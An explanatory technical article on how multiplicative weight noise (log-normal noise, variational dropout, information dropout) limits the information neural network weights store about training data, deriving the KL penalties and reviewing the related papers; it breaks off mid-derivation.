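# Limiting the information in neural network weights with multiplicative noise: log-normal noise, variational dropout and information dropout

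## What it means for weights to hold information, and how noise limits it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples, so the weights end up holding information about those examples. Some of this information describes patterns that also hold for new data, and the rest describes accidents of the particular examples. A network that relies on those accidents has memorised its training set. A family of methods developed mostly since 2015 multiplies each weight by random noise, which limits how precisely the weight can store information. These methods also add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the noise shrinks. The idea of penalising information in weights dates from 1993.

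### Training, overfitting and dropout

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to produce its activation. A classification network outputs a probability for every possible label. Its cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. With ten possible labels, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and a confident correct answer gives a loss close to zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the total loss through many small changes to the weights, computing each change from a small random batch of examples.

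A network overfits when its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on fresh examples rises. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout as a remedy in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Dropout omits a random half of the units on each training case, so that no unit can become useful only when a few particular others are present. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) explain in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* that dropout is a form of multiplicative noise. If units are dropped with probability p and the surviving activations are divided by 1 − p, the random multiplier on each activation has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is a half. A Gaussian multiplier with the same mean and variance works as well or better.

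The largest language models no longer use dropout, because they are trained on most of their text only once and so overfit little. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it performed better. But unique text is running short, and developers now repeat some of it. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that ordinary models of 80 million parameters tolerated about eight passes over the same data. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, began to perform worse at four. Strong dropout helped considerably when data was repeated many times, but no method fully matched training on unique data.

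Choosing a dropout rate does not by itself tell anyone how much a network may store. For that one needs a unit of storage.

### Measuring information

The entropy of a random variable X is the average of −ln p(X). It measures, in nats, how uncertain an observer is before seeing the value. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is 1 bit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much learning Y reduces the entropy of X, on average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q. It equals the average number of extra nats needed to describe samples from q with a code built for p rather than q, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

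As a toy example, suppose the dataset D is a single label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network has a single weight w that is also 0 or 1. Training copies the label into the weight but gets it wrong 10% of the time. Before seeing w, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about D. After seeing w, the observer has 0.325 nats left, the entropy of a binary variable with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The weight therefore holds 0.368 nats of information about the dataset, or about 0.53 bits.

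The KL divergence gives the same number. The weight follows a 90:10 distribution given either label and a 50:50 distribution averaged over both, so the divergence between them is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. In general, mutual information is the average KL divergence from the distribution of w given D to the distribution of w averaged over all D.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, apply this measure to a whole network. They define the information in the weights, I(w; D), as the mutual information between the trained weights w and the training set D. Both must be random, because one finished network and one fixed dataset leave no uncertainty for either to remove about the other. The dataset is therefore treated as a random draw from its source, and the network is trained on it with random initial weights and random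 batches. I(w; D) measures how well the resulting weights identify the dataset. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, accordingly describe a learning algorithm as a noisy channel that takes in a dataset and outputs a trained model.

So I(w; D) is a property of a training procedure and a source of data, and it can't be calculated from a single set of trained weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to measure the information one model holds about one example, so they used a different definition of information, based on how much shorter a description of the example becomes when the model is available.

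### Why exact weights can hold unlimited information

If training is deterministic and the weights w and data D are real numbers, their mutual information I(w; D) is usually infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves more generally that a continuous variable and a continuous function of it have infinite mutual information.

We can divide the range of the output into n equally likely cells. The input determines the cell, so the output carries about ln n nats of information on the input, and this has no upper limit because n can be arbitrarily large. Even when the data are discrete, two different datasets nearly always lead to slightly different weights, so exact weights would in principle identify the whole dataset.

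The mutual information between an algorithm's output and its data can be infinite even when the algorithm overfits very little. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that outputs only the average of some Gaussian measurements. The mutual information is infinite because the far decimal places of the average depend on every measurement. Those decimals are useless for prediction, but they still count toward the mutual information.

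Computers round their numbers, which makes the information finite. According to *GILBO* (2018), converting a real number between −1 and 1 to the common 32-bit format leaves 26 bits of information, while keeping only its sign leaves 1. But numerical precision is a poor guide to how much information training stores. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which a model can only memorize, and found a capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the capacity only to 3.83. Some networks need very little precision. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

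One could round the weights and count the bits needed to store them. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, rejected this because the number of bits does not change smoothly with the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training. They added Gaussian noise to the weights instead.

### Noise as a cap

Let training produce a value ŵ that varies from dataset to dataset with variance S, and add to it independent Gaussian noise of variance V. The noisy weight is then the output of what communication engineers call a Gaussian channel. By Shannon's classic result it holds at most

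½ ln(1 + S/V)

nats about ŵ, and it cannot hold more about D than about ŵ. With S = 1 and V = 0.01 the cap is 2.31 nats, just enough to record one label out of ten. With V = 1 it is 0.35 nats, and as V goes to zero it grows without limit, which is the infinite case again. The cap depends on the range of the signal as well as on the noise: a weight that can wander over a huge range can still record a good deal through heavy noise.

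Noise of a fixed size treats large and small weights differently. A disturbance of about 0.01 leaves a weight of 5 with roughly three meaningful digits and wipes out a weight of 0.01 altogether. Multiplicative noise disturbs each weight in proportion to its size. At 1 per cent, the weight of 5 moves by about 0.05 and the weight of 0.01 by about 0.0001, so both keep about two significant digits. Logarithms make the reason plain. If w = ŵε, with ε the random multiplier, then

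ln|w| = ln|ŵ| + ln|ε|,

and the noise has the same spread on the logarithmic scale whatever the value of ŵ.

Kingma and colleagues connect this with floating-point numbers, which computers store as an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. Under a prior that is flat in ln|w|, they interpret the KL penalty as controlling how many significant digits a weight keeps. A fixed noise variance then sets a fixed limit on those digits, while a learned variance lets the limit differ from weight to weight.

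### A computable bound

The channel formula requires the spread of ŵ over all possible datasets, and I(w; D) itself requires the full distribution of the noisy weights over those datasets. Let q(w|D) be the distribution of the noisy weights after training on D, and let the marginal distribution q(w) be its average over datasets. Then I(w; D) is the average over D of KL(q(w|D) ‖ q(w)). Finding q(w) would require training on every dataset the source might have produced.

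The way round this is to replace q(w) with a prior p(w), any distribution fixed before looking at the training data. For every w,

ln[q(w|D)/p(w)] = ln[q(w|D)/q(w)] + ln[q(w)/p(w)].

Now average both sides, first over weights drawn from q(w|D) and then over datasets. The left side becomes the expected KL divergence to the prior. The first term on the right becomes I(w; D). The last term involves D only through w, and weights drawn in this two-stage way follow q(w), so it becomes KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)). Hence

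E_D KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)) = I(w; D) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information in the weights. The excess equals the mismatch between the prior and the marginal. In the toy case, if the prior gives w = 1 a probability of 0.8, the expected divergence is 0.591 nats, of which 0.368 are information and 0.223 are mismatch.

The bound holds for the average over datasets, but in practice there is only one dataset. In the toy case, the divergence to that prior is 0.037 nats if the label is 1, a tenth of the true information, and 1.146 nats if the label is 0. The KL divergence from a single training run is therefore an estimate of an upper bound, and it can be lower than the true information.

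*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) shows that the best prior is the marginal distribution of the weights, for which the mismatch is zero. Among priors that treat the weights as independent, the best is the product of the individual weights' marginals. Achille and Soatto suggest that one might approximate this product by training many times and recording how each weight varies. The KL divergence has a closed-form expression for log-normal noise with a prior flat in ln|w|.

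With the penalty in place, the loss is

L = (expected cross-entropy, summed over the training set) + β · KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)),

where the expectation runs over the noisy weights and β, the penalty weight, sets how much one nat of information costs. Training adjusts both the centre of the weight distribution and its noise. At β = 0 nothing rewards noise, and since noise usually raises the cross-entropy, training tends to remove it. At β = 1 the loss is that of variational inference, a standard way to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule would give. Achille and colleagues stress that q(w|D) need not approximate any posterior. One may choose it simply as a way of measuring how much precision the weights need.

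### The description-length view

Hinton and van Camp reached the same loss, with β = 1, by minimizing the length of a message. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training cases, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender fits a network and transmits its weights and then its errors, which together let the receiver reconstruct the outputs exactly. By the minimum description length principle, the best network makes the whole message shortest. A network that merely stores the outputs doesn't shorten the message, because its weights take as much space as the outputs would have.

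Sending every weight to the same high precision is, in their words, "a terrible waste of bits", because many weights tolerate a rough value. Their "bits back" argument shows how to send a noisy weight in fewer bits, even though it has both a mean and a variance. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the argument to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value w from the weight distribution q, to within a tiny tolerance t, and codes it with the agreed prior p, which takes −ln t − ln p(w) nats. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can run the same learning algorithm, recover q, and work out which random bits led to that choice of w. The receiver has therefore also gained those random bits, which amount to −ln t − ln q(w) nats and are subtracted from the length of the message. The tolerance cancels,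 so the average net length is KL(q ‖ p), which is finite however precisely the sender picks w.

The method was tested on one small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Error on 420 test cases, relative to always guessing the mean, was 0.967 without noise or penalty and 0.286 with both. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, gave 0.317 when tuned on the training data alone. The gain over weight decay was slight, and the 0.286 comes from the run with the lowest total cost out of five.

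They also found that when the full penalty applied from the start, training made all the weights equal and the network predicted the mean for every molecule. They avoided this by raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 1 in steps. But the equal-weights solution had the shortest total description of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it. The literal reading as a message is even less plausible in large networks. Achille and colleagues note that the description of millions of weights is easily longer than that of the labels, and they interpret how the KL divergence changes with β rather than its absolute value.

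### Which information the penalty removes

A shorter description is one reason to limit information. Achille and Soatto offer another, which starts from the cross-entropy itself. They suppose that an unknown parameter θ governs the source of the data. Nature draws θ, then the inputs x and labels y of the training set, and training draws w. Let p(y|x, w) be the best prediction of the training labels that anyone could make from x and w, and q(y|x, w) the prediction that the network actually makes. The expected cross-entropy on the training set is then

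H(y|x, θ) + I(θ; y|x, w) + E KL(p(y|x, w) ‖ q(y|x, w)) − I(y; w|x, θ).

The proof has three steps. First, cross-entropy equals the entropy H(y|x, w) plus the KL term. Second, H(y|x, w) equals H(y|x, w, θ) plus the information θ would add to the prediction, I(θ; y|x, w). Third, H(y|x, w, θ) equals H(y|x, θ) minus the information the weights contain about the labels beyond θ, I(y; w|x, θ).

The first term, the intrinsic error, is the uncertainty that would remain in the labels even if θ were known. The sufficiency term is the information about θ that the labels contain but the weights fail to capture. The KL term, which Achille and Soatto call efficiency, is the loss that results when the network makes imperfect use of its weights. The overfitting term is the information in the weights about these particular labels that is unrelated to θ. Only this term has a minus sign, so a network can lower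 its training loss by memorising the labels.

Adding the overfitting term back to the loss would cancel the incentive, but computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model. The information in the weights is an upper bound on it. Since θ affects the weights only through the data,

I(w; D) = I(w; θ) + I(w; D|θ),

and I(w; D|θ) is at least as large as the overfitting term. The equation also shows the weakness of the method: a penalty on I(w; D) falls on I(w; θ), the useful part, just as heavily.

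In practice, useful information and the information used to overfit differ in how they grow with the number of examples N. Achille and Soatto argue that the useful part can never exceed the entropy of θ, a constant, whereas overfitting requires information in proportion to N. The constant is a simplification, because more data determine a continuous parameter ever more precisely. Suppose θ is the mean of a Gaussian, with prior variance 1 and measurement variance 1. By the channel formula, N measurements carry ½ ln(1 + N) nats about it, which grows very slowly, from 2.31 nats for a hundred measurements to 4.61 for ten thousand. Memorising N random labels from ten classes takes N ln 10 nats, or 230 for a hundred labels and about 23,000 for ten thousand. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures memorisation with the same count, summing over the training set how far the model improves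 on uniform guessing for each label.

Memorisation in real networks grows linearly with the size of the dataset only until the weights reach capacity. Morris and colleagues divide what a model stores in much the same way, into information about the source of the data and "unintended memorization" of the sample. When they trained models on random strings, the stored information rose with the size of the dataset and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then unintended memorisation fell and they learned general patterns instead.

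An information penalty can create that shortage of room without more data or a smaller network. Storing one nat about a random label lowers the total loss by at most one nat, while storing one nat about θ can improve the prediction on every example, so the penalty should remove the useful information last. Whether training behaves this way has to be tested by experiment, most directly with networks trained on random labels.

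## Log-normal noise: a closed formula for the information

Adding KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)) to a training loss requires an expression for it that is easy to compute and differentiate. Achille and Soatto choose a noise and a prior that both become simple on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the KL term to −½ ln α for each weight, plus a constant.

### The model

Training stores a number ŵ for each weight, but the network computes with the noisy value

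w = ε ŵ.

The multiplier ε is log-normal, meaning that ln ε is normally distributed, here with mean −α/2 and variance α. Each weight has its own independent multiplier and may have its own α.

Giving ln ε a mean of −α/2 stops the noise from inflating the weight on average. A step of 0.1 up on the logarithmic scale multiplies a weight by 1.105 and a step of 0.1 down multiplies it by 0.905, so the two factors average 1.005 rather than 1. In general, if ln ε has mean m and variance α, then ε has mean exp(m + α/2), which equals 1 when m = −α/2. The variance of ε is then exp(α) − 1. For weak noise this is close to α (0.01005 when α = 0.01), so √α is roughly the relative error, and α = 0.01 means noise of about 10 per cent. For strong noise the two differ more, and at α = 1 the variance of ε is 1.72. Dropout at a rate of one half produces a variance of 1, which log-normal noise matches when α =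 ln 2, or about 0.69.

*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) had earlier applied the same kind of noise to activations. In that paper ln ε has mean zero, so ε has median 1 instead of mean 1. Its α is the standard deviation of ln ε, which is the square root of the α defined above.

The prior is log-uniform, with density p(w) = c/|w|. It gives a weight the same probability of lying between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, or between 1 and 10. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total probability is infinite. This makes the prior improper and leaves an undetermined constant in the formula.

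### The derivation

Take a single weight and write u = ln|w|. Log-normal noise is always positive, so w keeps the sign of ŵ, and u is enough to determine it. The quantity to compute is

KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)) = ∫ q(w|D) ln[q(w|D)/p(w)] dw.

The first step is to change the variable from w to u. A density in w becomes a density in u on multiplication by |dw/du|, which is |w|. Both densities acquire this factor, it cancels in their ratio, and the divergence stays the same. In terms of u, the weight distribution is normal with mean m = ln|ŵ| − α/2 and variance α, while the prior c/|w| becomes the constant c. Hence

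KL = ∫ N(u; m, α) ln N(u; m, α) du − ln c.

The integral is the average of ln N, which is minus the entropy, so

KL = −H(N(m, α)) − ln c.

The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ ln(2πeα), whatever its mean. Substituting this gives

KL = −½ ln α − ½ ln(2πe) − ln c = −½ ln α + C.

The noise and the prior both treat the weights as independent, so the divergences of separate weights add up. For the whole network,

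KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)) = −½ Σ ln αᵢ + C,

where C now collects the constants of all the weights. This is Proposition 4.1 of Achille and Soatto. On average over datasets, the left side is an upper bound on I(w; D), as for any prior.

One line of the published proof writes the divergence as H(N(μ, α)) plus a constant, but the entropy term should be negative, −H(N(μ, α)). The sentence below the proof repeats the error, though the final formula is correct. A less noisy weight has a lower entropy and stores its value more precisely, so its penalty should be larger. With a plus sign the penalty would be +½ ln α, and removing noise would reduce it. The corresponding proofs in *Information Dropout* and in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2017) have the minus sign. The 2017 paper applies log-normal noise to the outputs of neurons to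 find out which neurons a network can do without.

### Why the size of the weight drops out

The formula contains α but not ŵ. On the logarithmic scale, changing ŵ shifts the bell curve without changing its width, and the prior has the same height everywhere. Weights of 5 and 0.0005 therefore have the same penalty if their noise is the same. Shrinking a weight towards zero does not change the penalty, and only more noise lowers it.

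Kingma and colleagues prove the same cancellation for any continuous multiplicative noise. Under a log-uniform prior, the divergence is −H(w) + E ln|w| plus a constant. Multiplying ε by ŵ stretches its density, which adds ln|ŵ| to both the entropy H(w) and the average E ln|w|, and these additions cancel because the two terms have opposite signs.

They needed this result because ordinary dropout training adjusts the centres of the weights only to fit the data. For such training to count as variational inference, the penalty must not depend on the centres, and they show that this holds only for the log-uniform prior. If the prior's density in u were exp(−r(u)) for some function r, the penalty would contain the average of r(ln|ŵ| + ln ε). As the noise shrinks, this average approaches r(ln|ŵ|), which is independent of ŵ only if r is constant.

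With other priors, the penalty depends on the size of the weight. If the prior were flat in w itself, the penalty would gain the terms −ln|ŵ| + α/2. Doubling a weight would then lower the penalty by 0.69 nats, so the penalty would favor enlarging every weight. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 adds ½ŵ² exp(α) to these terms, which penalizes large weights much as weight decay does.

A symmetry argument leads to the same prior. Suppose a density should give any interval of positive weights the same probability after we multiply all the weights by a factor k. Then p(w) = k p(kw) for every k. Setting w = 1 gives p(k) = p(1)/k, which is the log-uniform density. Negative weights follow the same rule.

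This symmetry is desirable for neural networks. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If one doubles all the weights and the bias leading into such a unit and halves the weights leading out of it, the network computes the same function. Under multiplicative noise and a log-uniform prior, the penalty also stays the same. *Information Dropout* makes a broader claim, that a ReLU network with a softmax output, the function that turns final scores into probabilities, is unaffected when all weights, biases and activations are multiplied by a constant. At best this holds for which label scores highest, because the probabilities change. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling the scores gives 0.88 and 0.12.

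Symmetry is also no evidence that trained weights are distributed log-uniformly. This matters because the bound is tight only if the prior resembles the marginal distribution of the weights. Achille and Soatto write that the log-uniform prior "closely matches" the distributions of weights in trained networks, and they cite *Information Dropout* for this. But the histogram in that paper shows activations, not weights, from one layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images. The claim about weights may be true, but this citation does not support it.

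### One weight at several noise levels

A weight with ŵ = 0.5 and α = 0.01 has a score of −½ ln 0.01 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, up to the constant. The noisy weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55 about 68 per cent of the time. The table gives the corresponding figures for other noise levels.

| Noise variance α | Middle 68% of noisy values | Score −½ ln α (nats) | Score (bits) | Significant decimal digits |
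|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 4.61 | 6.64 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.61 | 2.32 | 0.7 |
| 0.16 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.4 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.56 | 0.03 to 0.69 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −0.2 |

In the lower rows most of the noisy values fall below 0.5, and rare large values keep the mean at 0.5.

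Multiplying α by 4 lowers the score by one bit, since −½ ln(4α) = −½ ln α − ln 2. The noisy weight then covers a range twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, so half as many values remain distinguishable. In a network with a million weights, quadrupling every α lowers the penalty by a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

Much smaller changes in the noise can still change the score by as much as the information in a dataset's labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 115,000 nats, or 0.115 nats per weight in a network with a million weights. Raising every α by 26 per cent lowers the score by that amount. The network would not necessarily forget the labels, because the score measures how precisely it stores its weights, not what that precision is used for.

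The last column of the table is the score divided by ln 10 (about 2.30). This equals −log₁₀ √α, the number of significant decimal digits if we treat one standard deviation of the noise as the limit of precision. At α = 0.01, the first digit of the weight is meaningful and the next is mostly noise.

Kingma and colleagues support this reading with the floating-point format, in which the exponent sets a power of 2 and the significant digits, called the mantissa, are binary. The format has as many numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1. Random bits in the exponent and mantissa therefore produce numbers close to log-uniform over a finite range, which makes the format a nearly optimal code for a receiver with a log-uniform prior. Noise makes the last bits of the mantissa useless. At α = 0.01 about 3.3 binary digits remain, and quadrupling α removes one more. Kingma and colleagues mistakenly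 put the range of single-precision numbers at roughly 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸, apparently because the exponent has 8 bits, but this affects only the constant. Neklyudov and colleagues note that the actual range for positive numbers is 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A recent optimizer happens to use log-normal noise with almost the same precision as the number format in its forward passes. In *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks*, Nishida, Kıral and colleagues (2025) fixed the standard deviation of ln ε at 0.125, which makes α equal to 1/64 and the score exactly 3 bits. They ran the forward passes in MXFP6, a six-bit format with a 3-bit mantissa. Rounding errors in such a format grow with the size of the number, so noise that grows in the same way is less likely to be lost in rounding.

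Nishida and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 52 billion tokens of text. With their noisy optimizer, the validation loss was 2.925 with 16-bit forward passes and 2.927 with MXFP6. With AdamW, a standard optimizer without weight noise, the loss rose from 2.937 to 3.015. The AdamW runs used shorter text sequences, so the comparison is not quite even. At that length, the noisy optimizer had a loss of 2.961 with 16-bit passes. It is also unclear how much the noise contributed. When they switched it off but kept the rest of their optimizer, GPT-2 in MXFP6 finished with a similar loss, although its weights grew larger. The experiment shows that a network of this size can train well with about three binary digits of precision per weight, but they did not penalise α or test memorisation.

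### How log-normal noise differs from Gaussian noise

The usual alternative is a Gaussian multiplier with mean 1 and variance α. The probability that it is negative, and so flips the weight's sign, is 0.6 per cent at α = 0.16 and 16 per cent at α = 1. Log-normal noise is always positive, so it never flips the sign. Neklyudov and colleagues count this as an advantage for noise on activations. The output of a ReLU is never negative, but Gaussian noise can make it negative during training. At test time the network uses the mean of the noise instead, so later layers no longer receive the negative inputs they were trained on. Flipping the sign of a weight reverses whether an input raises or lowers a unit's total.

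Because the sign is permanent, the noise also can't remove the information it carries. If some datasets lead to ŵ = 0.5 and others to ŵ = −0.5, the sign of the noisy weight shows which kind it came from, however large α is. Under a prior that gives each sign a probability of one half, the sign contributes ln 2 nats, or one bit, of information. This bit is included in C, so α has no effect on it. Gaussian noise gradually erases the sign as α grows, because the multiplier becomes almost as likely to be negative as positive.

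In the model of Achille and Soatto, training can still change a weight's sign, because gradient descent can move ŵ through zero. The optimizer used by Nishida and colleagues also updates the weights by multiplication, so it cannot change their sign. They therefore represent each weight as the difference between two positive numbers, each with its own noise, which doubles the number of values to train. This difference can change sign, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, the noise is large relative to the difference. The score of 3 bits therefore applies to each of the two numbers, not to their difference.

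The penalties also behave differently under strong noise. When the variance α of a Gaussian multiplier ε is large, its mean of 1 hardly matters, and ε is roughly √α times a standard normal variable. Increasing α further shifts the distribution of ln|ε| without widening it. The log-uniform prior is flat on a log scale, so this shift doesn't change the penalty, which levels off. With log-normal noise, α is the variance of ln ε, and the penalty falls by one bit each time α quadruples, without limit. Increasing α from 100 to 400 lowers the penalty as much as increasing it from 0.01 to 0.04, even though a weight with α = 100 is already useless.

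Neklyudov and colleagues count it as a benefit that a log-normal distribution approaches the log-uniform prior as its variance grows, because a model that has seen no data can then match its prior exactly. But this also makes the training problem ill-posed. In a classifier with ten labels, setting every ŵ close to zero gives uniform guesses and a data loss of N ln 10 nats on N examples. Raising α without limit then leaves the data loss unchanged while the penalty falls towards minus infinity. For any β above zero, the best possible solution is therefore a network that has learned nothing. Training that starts with weak noise may still settle at a useful local minimum, but a sound objective needs a limit on α or a proper prior.

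Achille and Soatto chose log-normal noise mainly because it gives a closed formula for the information. They report that Gaussian noise made training slightly more stable, and they used it in some of their experiments, with a numerical approximation to the penalty. Their theory needs only minor changes to cover Gaussian noise.

### Why the score is not yet an amount of information

The score is negative when α is above 1. At α = 4, for example, it is −0.69 nats. The score alone therefore can't be a mutual information or a KL divergence between two proper distributions, since neither is ever negative. The negative values appear because Achille and Soatto drop the constant C after proving the formula, on the grounds that an additive constant doesn't affect the optimisation.

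The point at which the score crosses zero is therefore a convention. Measuring the size of weights in powers of 10 instead of powers of e would make the variance on the logarithmic scale 5.3 times smaller and raise every score by 0.83 nats. The difference between the scores of two noise levels would stay the same.

The score leaves out S, the variance of ln|ŵ| from one training set to another, which the formula for a Gaussian channel includes. By that formula, the noisy weight, apart from its sign, can hold at most ½ ln(1 + S/α) nats about the data. With S = 1, this cap is 2.31 nats at α = 0.01, almost the same as the score of 2.30. At α = 1 it is 0.35 nats against a score of 0, and at α = 4 it is 0.11 against −0.69. When the noise is weak, the cap is close to −½ ln α + ½ ln S, so it falls by nearly one bit each time α quadruples, close to the score's drop of one bit. When the noise is strong,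 the cap approaches zero while the score keeps falling.

Nishida and colleagues cite measurements of synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, whose sizes fall into 26 distinguishable levels on a logarithmic scale. Each synapse can therefore hold about log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. This calculation includes both the full range of sizes and the precision within it, whereas −½ ln α includes only the precision.

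## Gaussian noise: variational dropout and its approximate penalty

Variational dropout, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses Gaussian noise and predates the log-normal method. Its penalty has no formula as short as −½ ln α, so people compute it with either an approximation or a special function. However, the penalty stops falling once the noise is strong, which allows training to delete weights that the network doesn't need.

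### From dropout to noisy weights

Binary dropout at rate p has nearly the same effect on a unit as multiplying its inputs by Gaussian noise N(1, α) with the same variance, α = p/(1 − p). The unit adds up many noisy weighted inputs, so by the central limit theorem the sum is roughly Gaussian in both cases. A dropout rate of 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.25, and a rate of 0.95 to α = 19.

In the product aξθ, it makes no difference whether the noise ξ multiplies the input or the weight. We can leave the input alone and treat the weight as random. Then w = ξθ has mean θ and variance αθ², so

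w ~ N(θ, αθ²),

where θ corresponds to ŵ in the log-normal model. The unit's total has mean Σ aᵢθᵢ and variance α Σ aᵢ²θᵢ², just as it does when the noise is on the inputs.

Dropout differs from independent weight noise when one input feeds several units. Dropout multiplies all the weights leaving that input by the same random number, whereas independent weight noise uses a separate random number for each weight. Kingma and colleagues tested both versions. The version with shared noise has one penalty term per input instead of one per weight.

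Dropout also draws new noise for every training example, but the data loss is the same as if the whole dataset shared a single draw of the weights. The loss is a sum of averages over the noise, one for each example, and sharing the noise between examples leaves each average unchanged. Sharing only affects how much the gradients fluctuate.

Dropout training counts as variational inference only under the log-uniform prior, which makes the penalty independent of θ. If α is also fixed, the penalty is constant, so Gaussian dropout was already minimising the variational loss.

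The penalty makes it possible to learn a separate α for each layer, unit or weight. If training adjusted α to lower the data loss alone, α would usually shrink to zero, because noise makes predictions worse.

Kingma and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Learned noise matched or outperformed fixed noise in every condition they tested. It helped most in small networks, which often underfit at the usual fixed dropout rates and for which the learned rates were much lower. They got their best results after dividing the penalty by 3, which makes β one third instead of 1. They also kept α at or below 1, because when α became very large, the gradients fluctuated so much that training could rarely bring it down again.

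### Why the penalty has no simple formula

For any continuous multiplicative noise ε under a log-uniform prior, the penalty is E ln|ε| minus the entropy of ε, plus a constant. The entropy of N(1, α) is ½ ln(2πeα), so

KL = −½ ln α + E ln|ε| + C.

With log-normal noise, the average of ln ε cancels against a matching term in the entropy, but with Gaussian noise it remains. The average of ln|ε| over a normal distribution with mean 1 has no closed form in elementary functions.

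A power series might seem to solve the problem. Writing ε = 1 + √α z, with z a standard normal variable, and averaging the expansion of the logarithm term by term gives

−α/2 − 3α²/4 − 5α³/2 − …

At α = 0.01, the first two terms add up to −0.00508, which is correct to that precision. At α = 1, the first three terms are −0.5, −0.75 and −2.5, and later terms keep growing in magnitude, although the true average is −0.21. The expansion of ln(1 + x) holds only when x is between −1 and 1, and strong noise often falls outside that range.

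### Two approximations and an exact gradient

Kingma and colleagues computed the average numerically and fitted a cubic polynomial to it:

KL ≈ C − ½ ln α − 1.16145124 α + 1.50204118 α² − 0.58629921 α³.

They plotted the polynomial for α between about 0.05 and 1, where it is 0.03 to 0.04 nats lower than the exact penalty. This error is nearly constant, and a constant error does not affect training, so the polynomial works well in that range. It does not work outside the range. At α = 20, it gives a penalty of about −4,100 nats for a single weight, so training without a limit on α would increase the noise regardless of the data.

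They also suggest dropping E ln|ε| altogether. They state that this average is never positive, which would make C − ½ ln α an upper bound on the penalty, with the same form as the log-normal penalty. The bound holds for α up to 1, the range they used, but the average becomes positive at α ≈ 2.4, and beyond that point C − ½ ln α is less than the penalty.

A formula for all values of α came from Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*:

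KL ≈ ½ ln(1 + 1/α) + k₁[1 − S(k₂ + k₃ ln α)],

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, k₁ = 0.63576, k₂ = 1.87320 and k₃ = 1.48695. They built it from the two extremes. For weak noise the penalty behaves like −½ ln α, and for strong noise it approaches a constant, and the first term does both. What remained looked like a sigmoid curve in ln α, so they fitted one. The largest error is below 0.009 nats over the whole range, compared with 0.04 for the polynomial on α ≤ 1. They set the constant so that the penalty approaches zero as α goes to infinity.

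The first term on its own is the exact penalty for a different prior. Nazarov and Burnaev (2020), in *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks*, describe a variant that Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov proposed in 2018, in which each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and a variance fitted during training. The variance that minimizes the penalty is θ² + αθ², and the penalty then equals ½ ln(1 + 1/α). But the penalty bounds I(w; D) only if the prior is fixed before seeing the data, so the bound does not hold for this variant.

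An exact expression also exists. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, write the penalty as an infinite series. With u = 1/(2α) and the constant set as in 2017, the series simplifies to

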